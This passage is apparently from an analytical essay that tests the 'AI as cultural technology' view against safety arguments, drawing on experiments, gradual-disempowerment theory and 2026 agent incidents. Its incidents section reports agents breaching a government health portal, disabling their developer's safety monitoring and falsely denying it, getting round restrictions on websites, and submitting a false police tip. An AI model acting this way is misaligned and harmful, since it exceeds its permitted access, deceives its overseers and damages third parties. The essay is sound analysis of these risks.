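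None of the statement's eleven points of agreement concerns the narrowing of culture or who profits from other people's writing. Two months earlier, Farrell had warned that a conversation between these camps would leave important things out.

### Losing influence without a rogue AI

One group of safety researchers has come much closer to the framing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future through the economy, the state and culture, without any AI plotting to seize power. These systems serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, there is less pressure on each system to respond to what people want.

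The process could reinforce itself, even though each step may look sensible to the people who take it. A company that replaces its staff with AI gains an advantage, so its rivals follow. Governments come to depend more on taxes from AI companies than on wage taxes, and the companies can spend some profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

This argument has much in common with Farrell and Shalizi's. Both locate the danger in institutions, and neither depends on AI having a will of its own. Kulveit and colleagues are far more pessimistic, however, and think the loss could be permanent and amount to an existential catastrophe. Farrell and colleagues look to the history of print and markets, in which people eventually won some protection through politics. But those people had bargaining power because they could strike, refuse to fight or stop paying taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect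 AI to take that power away.

The disagreement therefore depends on how completely AI can replace people. If models continue to rely on human culture and judgement, as the framing holds, people will keep some of their bargaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar position to Farrell's. They worry about "the current path of capitalism" and consider such slow-building risks extremely serious, but unlikely to be existential.

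### Does talk of superintelligence distract people?

Gradual disempowerment makes it harder to sort AI risks into present harms and science fiction. Critics of AI safety still often say that fear of superintelligence distracts from harms that are already happening. Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI in September 2026, and that this happened about once a year.

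Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the charge in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms (such as bias), or its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

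This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, in which ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is weaker evidence about legislators, journalists and research funders, whose time and money are limited. Reading a few headlines also influences people much less than years of news coverage.

The experiments also don't address the possibility that a remedy for one risk makes another worse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting advanced AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power. Making it widely available would reduce that concentration but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. Farrell and colleagues worry about concentrated power, so they have more reason to fear a policy of restricting AI to a few companies than a distracted public.

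### Critics from the humanities

Some scholars of language and literature agree that AI is a cultural technology but think the framing undervalues culture. Leif Weatherby, whose book *Language Machines* Farrell discussed in Programmable Mutter, objects to judging language models by their contact with the world. Gopnik values culture mainly because it stores what people have learned from reality, so she thinks a model that has only text lacks something essential. Weatherby starts from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word joins a sound to a concept and not directly to a thing. On this view, language is a system with its own structure, and a model that learns the structure has captured language itself, resulting in "culture, as a machine".

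This helps explain how models can write so well without having seen or touched anything. It is less useful for judging whether what they write is true. But Weatherby's practical worries are close to Farrell and Shalizi's. He expects LLMs to intensify bureaucracy by turning any data into summary prose, and any prose back into data.

In *A more interesting upside of AI* (2025), Underwood argues that a cultural technology is more than a consolation prize for failing to build AGI, although people tend to hear "this is like writing" as a put-down. He says humans are not vastly superior to bonobos in raw intelligence, and that language let humans transform the planet. Writing then let them examine language from outside and build new things with it, such as the novel and the scientific paper.

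Underwood thinks generative AI could do the same for habits of thought. Users of the image generator Midjourney can already create a code for a visual style that has no name and adjust its strength. In an experiment called Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic found the part inside a model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it until the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. With models trained on different languages or historical periods, scholars might compare whole ways of thinking and look for new ones. This would require models that differ substantially, and today's chatbots mostly don't. Underwood concedes that the same tools could be used for propaganda, and that the builders of a model such as Grok might manipulate the wider culture.

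## Do AI agents refute the framing?

Weatherby and Underwood accept that AI is a cultural technology and argue about how much that matters. Agentic AI raises a more basic problem for Farrell and colleagues, who also say that large models are not agents. Companies now build these models into systems that browse the web, write software and complete paid projects with little supervision.

### The case against agency

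Shalizi makes the case most sharply in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He argues that a prompt only gives the model text to continue, so a user who tells the model to be an agent gets the sort of text that tends to follow a description of an agent. In his view, models do not have goals even in the way a thermostat does. His one exception is a joke that a model's goal is to forget its prompt, since a model that went on writing forever would gradually lose all trace of it. He thinks worrying that such models will turn into uncontrollable AGI makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues "going feral".

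But the thermostat comparison also reveals a weakness in the argument. A thermostat measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room gets too cold. An agentic system adds this kind of feedback loop to a language model, which has none on its own. Its software runs the model, carries out the command that the model writes, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. If code fails a test, the next prompt includes the failure, and the model will often write a correction. Shalizi may be right about every step, but the system as a whole can still move towards a result and correct its errors.

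Gopnik's claim that models pass on knowledge but do not discover anything new rests on experiments. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compared five language models with 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot is the one that works. For comparison, the researchers also asked which object goes best with a compass.

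| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the object that works when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Random guessing would score about 33%. The weakest model did far worse than that on the practical problems because it kept choosing objects like the ruler.

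The other experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes a single blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by playing with the machine. The researchers then gave several models, including ChatGPT, written descriptions of the children's tests, and the models did not infer the right rules. The machine and the word "blicket" were invented so that nobody could solve the puzzle from general knowledge. Even so, some models cited the laboratory's published articles as the source of their answers.

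These results are dated, since GPT-4 was the best model available at the time. The blicket comparison was also uneven, because the children chose their own tests while the models only read about them.

### Do current systems meet the paper's criteria?

The *Science* article describes agents as able to act on a changing world, revise their models of it and design new goals. Current systems do act on the digital world. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues reported a rate of 2.5% for the best agent. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best system still falls short on most projects, and the index covers only remote work. Gopnik has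 pointed out that robots remain far behind language models, and a two-year-old learns mainly by handling things. So today's agents can act on a changing world online, but much less fully in the physical world.

They partly meet the second criterion, revising a model of the world. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, a study that Gopnik co-authored, repeated the blicket test but let the models choose their own experiments. The machine had four objects and two possible rules. Under one rule, any of the special objects would switch it on. Under the other, it needed all of them. There are 16 possible sets of special objects, so with two rules there are 32 explanations to choose from. The researchers measured how much a test helped by how many explanations it ruled out:

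information gained = log₂(explanations left before the test ÷ explanations left after it)

A test that cuts 32 explanations to 8 provides two bits of information, and getting down to a single explanation takes five.

GPT-5 fully solved 22 of 24 puzzles with the harder "all" rule and all 24 with the easier "any" rule. Among adults, 34 of 51 solved the "all" version and 48 of 51 the "any" version. Other models did much worse, and one solved only a single "all" puzzle. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally stayed below the top human performers, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have scored higher. A fairer comparison is the number of tests used on the "all" puzzles each solved, which was about 10 for GPT-5, about 11 for adults in general and 8.5 for the top performers.

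GPT-5's result is a large change from 2023 and from the earlier tests reviewed in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), in which models reliably found "any" rules but failed on "all" rules. But choosing among 32 explanations in a text game is far easier than working out how an unfamiliar part of the world behaves. Some researchers now divide the harder task into parts. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a language model proposes explicit models of a mechanism, and statistical software picks the experiments that would best tell them apart. The combined system revises its picture of the world, but the language model inside it does not change.

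Most agents have the same limitation. Their developers have finished training the model, so an agent can keep what it learns only in its prompt or in notes. Underwood compares such agents to the protagonist of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on written reminders. Like him, the agents sometimes fail to write things down.

### Can models discover anything?

In the podcast episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (Conversations with Tyler, recorded October 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that AI models could already prove theorems. Gopnik replied that the models had found patterns in the steps people write down when they solve problems and were reproducing those steps elsewhere. She compared them to a child who has learned the procedure for multiplication.

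A year later, on 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, followed in November and was also made with AI.

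Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models could not have copied them. Gopnik could still say that the ingredients came from human mathematics. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), by the five outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof, makes the related complaint that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on. This is the conflict between producers and distributors of information that Farrell and colleagues predicted. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and people still call their new theorems discoveries. In mathematics, at least, the claim that models only transmit knowledge no longer holds.

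Gopnik had set a different test, telling Cowen that she would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something new about the world. Cowen said models already did this in biology, and she did not address the example. Proofs do not settle whether models can pass her test, because a computer can check a proof without any contact with the physical world.

### What reinforcement learning changes

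Models can go beyond their training text partly because developers no longer train them only to imitate it. In reinforcement learning on tasks, a model attempts a problem many times, and software scores each attempt, for example by running the code or checking the proof. Training then makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. The score doesn't depend on whether a person would have written the same thing.

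In a common version of the method, the ideal result of training is

new share ∝ old share × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its old habits. To take invented numbers, suppose that 99% of a model's attempts copy a popular method that fails, and 1% use an unusual method that works. Success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and β is 0.1. The weight of the unusual method then grows from 0.01 to about 220 (0.01 × e¹⁰), while that of the popular method stays at 0.99. After training, the model uses the unusual method 99.6% of the time.

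Shalizi's description of a model as a sampler of what people have put on the internet does not fit this result well. Human text still matters, because training can strengthen only what the model sometimes tries, and its first attempts come from imitation. But repeated rounds of training can take the model well beyond those attempts. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes an unplanned effect of rewarding models only for correct answers. The models began to write out something like a debate, in which different points of view questioned and checked one another.

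### New goals, and the incidents of 2026

Current systems are furthest from meeting the third criterion, designing new goals. People still give agents their overall tasks, but agents set their own intermediate goals, and in 2026 some of these were goals that nobody wanted.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, Fortune). A few days later it described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring and one then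 falsely denied doing so (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News). OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic made similar disclosures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a Claude model sent false information to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*. The site marked the submission as spam.

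None of these cases shows an AI system inventing a purpose of its own. In most, the agent seems to have pursued an assigned task by means its developers had not approved. By the *Science* article's standard, the third criterion therefore remains unmet, unless intermediate goals count.

### Having goals and acting as if one had them

The incidents do not show whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, but loss of control depends on behaviour, specifically on whether a system pursues some end over many steps in ways that people fail to stop. If an agent keeps getting around the barriers that people put in its way, they have the same problem whether it wants something or is only continuing a text about a determined hacker.

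The incidents are evidence of part of that problem, because agents acted against their developers' intentions and people were sometimes slow to notice. But the companies could still correct the systems or cut off their access once they knew. To escape control for long, an agent would have to pursue a goal consistently while people tried to stop it.

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that large models can do this. They wrote in 2026 that LLMs are not optimizers, meaning systems that steer towards the best score on some goal, and that the models become "hot messes" as they go on reasoning. The phrase comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

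error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent mistake, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance. The researchers call variance's share of the error "incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

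Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

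This is evidence against the picture of AI as a single-minded schemer, but it supports Farrell and Shalizi less than they suggest. The researchers say that language models are not optimizers "prior to reinforcement learning", and that developers have to train them to act as optimizers, as developers now try to do. The researchers also measure the share of errors that are inconsistent, not the number of errors, so a newer model could fail far less often and still score as more incoherent. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

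Farrell and Shalizi's other defence is that even an AGI would produce lossy summaries. That is probably true, but it has little to do with control. An agent can achieve its goals with incomplete information, just as some generals have conquered neighbouring countries with incomplete maps.

### The authors diverge

Evans has moved furthest from the 2025 position. Evans and colleagues, who all work with a Google research team, accept that AI agents exist and expect billions or even trillions of them. They reject the idea that one giant mind will take over, because they think intelligence has always grown through social organization. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

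They propose to govern agents through institutions as well as training. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. They want similar roles for AI. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might check the government's own systems.

This keeps the framing's focus on institutions but drops its claim that AI systems are not agents. Checks and balances work best when the parties see things differently, but Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often give similar answers. An AI auditor might therefore miss the same problems as the system it audits. The plan also depends on agents staying within their roles, and agents failed to do so in the 2026 incidents.

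Gopnik has changed her position much less. She told Cowen that a kitten is an intelligent agent but probably won't change the world much, whereas a new cultural technology can. In a Los Angeles talk that the John Templeton Foundation supported and described on its website, she compared fears of superintelligence to the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes its maker's control. She called this story "a distraction from the real worries", which for her include misinformation, payment for creators and the power of a few companies. When someone asked what would change her mind about current systems, she described one that explored the external world on its own and changed what it thought as a result.

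That is a clear test, and GPT-5's success with the detector puzzles is a small step towards passing it. But it measures whether a system learns as a child does, and an agent that failed it could still do serious damage with what it had learned from human text.

In *The marionette theater of AI*, a February 2026 essay, Underwood compares the AI agents that post on the social network Bluesky to puppets, or to a witch's familiar, because each agent depends on a human patron who pays for its computer, sets its policies and connects it to an account. He is writing about taste, not safety, and leaves open whether agents have inner lives. He admires marionettes because they can fill a role completely, without self-consciousness, and says that on social media the role matters more than whatever lies behind it. This applies to harmful roles too. The patron can turn off the computer, but that protects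 people only if the patron is monitoring the agent.

### Harm without intentions

Farrell and Shalizi also defend the framing by arguing that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions either, yet have done enormous harm. The *Science* article gives the example of the 2008 financial crisis. Central banks had reduced the economy to a few key variables, which made it look stable while trouble built up in the housing market. On this view, AI agents could be dangerous and still belong with the older social technologies.

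This saves the comparison, but it concedes the safety writers' main point. If systems without intentions can escape people's control, showing that large models lack intentions doesn't show that they are safe. Unlike card catalogues, which are a reassuring comparison because they don't do anything, financial markets do a great deal, and people have often failed to stop them in time. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment starts from the same observation.

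AI agents may be harder to control than a bureaucracy in one respect. A bureaucracy acts through officials, who can refuse a cruel order or tell a journalist about it. When an agent takes over an official's work, that check disappears unless somebody builds a replacement.

The comparison does help with remedies, because people have learned to restrain markets without deciding whether markets have minds. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Similar rules could work for AI agents, but they depend on somebody noticing the problem quickly. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach about three months late.
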